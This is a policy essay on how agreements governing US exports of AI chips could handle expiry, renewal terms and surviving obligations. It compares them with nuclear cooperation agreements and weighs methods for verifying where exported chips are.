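South Korea's nuclear agreement requires consultations three years before its initial term ends. In a five-year chip agreement, the same lead time would start the talks after two years, when the parties would have little experience to discuss. But a few months would be too short. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, American officials spent a year in intensive talks with the UAE before the announcements of May 2025, and the first large licenses took another six months. That timetable suggests starting talks about 18 months before a chip agreement ends.

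If the talks ran late, the parties might want a short extension like the two-year one South Korea received in 2014. That extension did little harm because reactors and fuel hardly changed during it, but chips would change a great deal. If annual spending stayed constant and computing power per dollar rose 49 percent a year, a two-year extension of a five-year agreement would deliver about 1.4 times as much computing power as the original five years combined. If the computing power purchased grew 2.5-fold each year, the extension would deliver more than five times as much.

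A buyer that could count on such an extension would have little reason to settle. To give it more reason, the drafters could limit the extension to a few months or cap the computing power delivered during it. This suggestion is an inference from the arithmetic, and no published proposal seems to include it.

### Automatic continuation

Japan's nuclear agreement could continue unchanged in 2018 because its text still meant much the same as it had in 1988. The effect of a limit in a chip agreement would change over time, in a way that depends on the unit of measurement. A limit of 50,000 chips a year would allow more computing power every year as chips improved, while one of 50,000 H100 equivalents would allow the same amount each year, which would shrink relative to what other countries had.

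The drafters could make the limit rise over time. The Carnegie Endowment article suggests a similar approach for small orders that need no license, with a threshold of about 300 H100 equivalents that doubles each year for three years to allow for better chips. That would multiply the threshold by eight, while at the measured rate a dollar would buy only about 3.3 times as much performance after three years. An error of that size would matter little for small orders, but in a national limit that continued automatically it would grow until one side objected, and the government that benefited would have no reason to renegotiate.

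### Termination on notice

A notice period gives the buyer time to prepare, but also time to stockpile chips. A country given a year's notice could order as many chips as it could afford and use them for years. An agreement could prevent this by capping deliveries during the notice period at the previous year's level. The nuclear agreements with China and Japan contain no such cap. Their drafters had less need of one because the conditions on reactors and fuel that still apply after the agreements end are comparatively easy to check.

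To protect the buyer, a notice clause would also have to bar the United States from tightening its export rules during the notice period. American officials would probably insist on an exception for security emergencies, and the value of the clause would depend on how narrow that exception was.

Notice has more effect when the buyer rents computing power. IFP points out that American cloud companies can check their customers, keep records of use and revoke access, whereas a company that sells chips abroad loses this control once the chips cross the border. A government that could lose its cloud service at short notice would need time to move its data and software, so it would value a long notice period more than a chip owner would.

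### Obligations that outlast the agreement

Like the nuclear agreement with China, a chip agreement could keep some conditions in force after it expires, such as bans on resale and on certain users, until the owner scraps the chips. These obligations would probably last about a decade, compared with 60 years or more for a reactor. The drafters should also keep the duty to report inventories in force, which the agreement with China does not do.

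They would then have to decide what to do about AI models. Nuclear conditions extend to the plutonium that American fuel produces, and the equivalent would be a condition on models trained with American chips. The Diffusion Rule contained a similar condition. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it would have barred companies from storing the weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) in countries under an arms embargo if the model was trained on the largest clusters. Elsewhere, only companies based in close allied countries could have received those weights, under strict cybersecurity standards.

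But a model is a file, and its owner can store copies in any number of places. An agreement could require the buyer to delete its models at expiry, but inspectors could not confirm that no copies remained. A government that expected to lose access to chips would also have a reason to train as many models as possible before the end date.

### Why computation is harder to check than plutonium

Chips are easier to count than plutonium. Each advanced chip contains a unique cryptographic key, while measurement error at a large reprocessing plant can leave many kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for. But a correct count of chips is weaker evidence that nobody is misusing them. To use plutonium in a weapon, a government has to remove it or change its form, and inspectors can look for signs of either. A chip can switch from a permitted program to a forbidden one without leaving its rack. Its user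 may be in another country, and showing the program to an inspector might reveal a company's trade secrets.

AI compute also has no stable equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium per bomb. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months. At that rate, a country with an eighth of the computing power needed to train a model could train it two years later on the same chips. Old chips would therefore become more useful for reaching any fixed level of danger, even as they became less useful for competing with the leaders.

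Avellar and Grunewald rated ten methods of checking exported chips that the United States could introduce within about a year. The three they rated highly effective all check where chips are. Of the two methods that check what chips do, they rated one medium and the other low. The better one audits how much computing power a cloud company has supplied to each customer. This might reveal a suspiciously large project but would not identify the program.

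### Checking where chips are

The most direct of the three highly rated methods is to send inspectors, who compare serial numbers with export records. This can fail if the owner prepares for the visit. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers allegedly replaced the missing servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs.

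Officials could also pick chips at random and ask their owners to send them to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. These checks would require a registry of who owns each chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. It finds that seven include a registry of chip locations, while only three include export controls on AI chips.

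The third method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. A server at a known location sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with its own key. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending the message, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. If the server were in Abu Dhabi, that would rule out China. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

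The owner can evade the test by slowing the replies, which makes the location less certain, or by using faster connections to make a distant chip seem closer. An attacker who controlled one of the servers could falsify the reply times. The chip also has to be running and connected, so the method can't locate one that is stored in a warehouse or being shipped.

Congress may soon require some form of location check for advanced chips exported to any country. Legislators want to include this requirement, the Chip Security Act, in the annual defense bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker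 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on December 3 Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled his support for the chip measures.

The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among methods that include periodic audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move incriminating equipment before an expected inspection. This is a fair criticism of fixed schedules, though the department could choose surprise visits or signal checks instead. The requirement would apply to exported chips whether or not an agreement was in force, so it could presumably support obligations that continue after an agreement ends.

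Enforcement would still be harder after expiry. During an agreement, a buyer that turns inspectors away may lose its next delivery, but the United States has less to withhold once deliveries have stopped. Nuclear agreements can rely on IAEA inspections under separate treaties, but no equivalent body inspects chips. Belfield proposed an international AI agency that would eventually inspect data centers, and it could continue to do so after a bilateral agreement ended.

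### Chips with time-limited licenses

Expiry would have a much stronger effect if it could stop chips the buyer already had. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a license that allows a chip a fixed number of calculations. The chip counts them, and when it reaches the limit it shuts down or slows severely until an outside authority issues a new license. In a related design, the license runs out after a set time.

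Neither design is ready for an agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that hardware-enforced licenses still need research and development, while governments can use ordinary export controls now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a more detailed version, in which a chip runs only programs that a verifier has approved, is two to five years away. It also warns that existing hardware may be very difficult to protect against tampering.

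Even if the technology worked, buyers would have good reason to refuse it. The United States can ask for a reactor back under some nuclear agreements, but it cannot turn one off from Washington. IFP already expects some countries to keep American AI out of critical operations because they fear the United States could use it against them, and a license that ended with the agreement would confirm that fear.

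A less threatening version would separate the chip license from the renewal of the agreement. After the agreement expired, the authority would keep renewing the license as long as the buyer honored its surviving obligations. It could refuse only for a listed violation. The United States would then have something to withhold if the buyer turned inspectors away, and a dispute over future deliveries would not shut down existing services. This arrangement is an inference from the two problems, and it would need an authority that both governments trusted.

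### Short terms or long ones

The argument for short terms starts with how quickly chips become obsolete. A supplier that can withhold the next generation has real bargaining power at every renewal, even if it does nothing to the chips it has already sold. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure that may join the defense bill, shows how much a short interruption can matter. It would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). If prices continue to follow the trend, a dollar will buy about 1.8 times as much performance by the end of that period. Lifting the ban then would give China access to chips well behind the best.

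Short terms would also be less risky for a chip buyer than for a reactor owner, who needs decades of fuel and parts to recover the cost of the plant. The analyst quoted by Fortune calculated that an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137 percent. At that rate a buyer could recover the price of its chips within a three-year agreement, so the supplier could not exploit that investment at renewal. But the buildings and power lines last much longer, and the supplier could still exploit the buyer's investment in those.

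Governments also forecast badly. American officials misjudged the growth of China's nuclear arsenal within five years of signing a 30-year agreement, and AI is changing faster than nuclear weapons did. A short term would limit how long a mistake about quantities or security conditions could last.

The main argument for long terms is that short ones would push buyers toward other suppliers. Egan reports that even close American allies have called for computing power from countries other than the United States. If Washington demanded new concessions every two or three years, more of them would pay for alternatives. IFP cites estimates that China made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, far fewer than it needed at home. IFP expected American companies to produce about 11 million. So a buyer may have little choice of supplier at a renewal in 2028 but much more by 2036.

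This gives the two sides opposite interests. The United States would want renewals to come early, while its lead was large, and a buyer would want a long commitment to avoid renegotiating during that period. Washington could therefore offer a longer term in exchange for better inspection, as Japan accepted tighter controls in return for long-term US consent to reprocessing.

Frequent renewals would also take a lot of work. The United States has 26 nuclear agreements. With 30-year terms, it would renew fewer than one a year on average, and with three-year terms, almost nine. The Carnegie Endowment article warned that the State and Commerce departments lacked the staff to negotiate dozens of separate chip deals. If officials could not keep up, they would either extend agreements without much thought or accidentally hold up sales.

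Short terms would probably work best inside a longer agreement. The two governments could fix the rules on inspection, resale and surviving obligations for ten years and settle the quantity of chips every two years. Hussain's proposal to make yearly imports depend on compliance has some of the same features. Washington could still respond to new risks, and inspectors would keep their access when the two sides disagreed about quantities. The buyer would still worry about the next allocation, so the agreement should guarantee a minimum delivery unless the buyer had broken a stated rule. A larger guaranteed minimum would reduce the buyer's need to hedge, but it would also reduce how much the United States could withhold at the next review.
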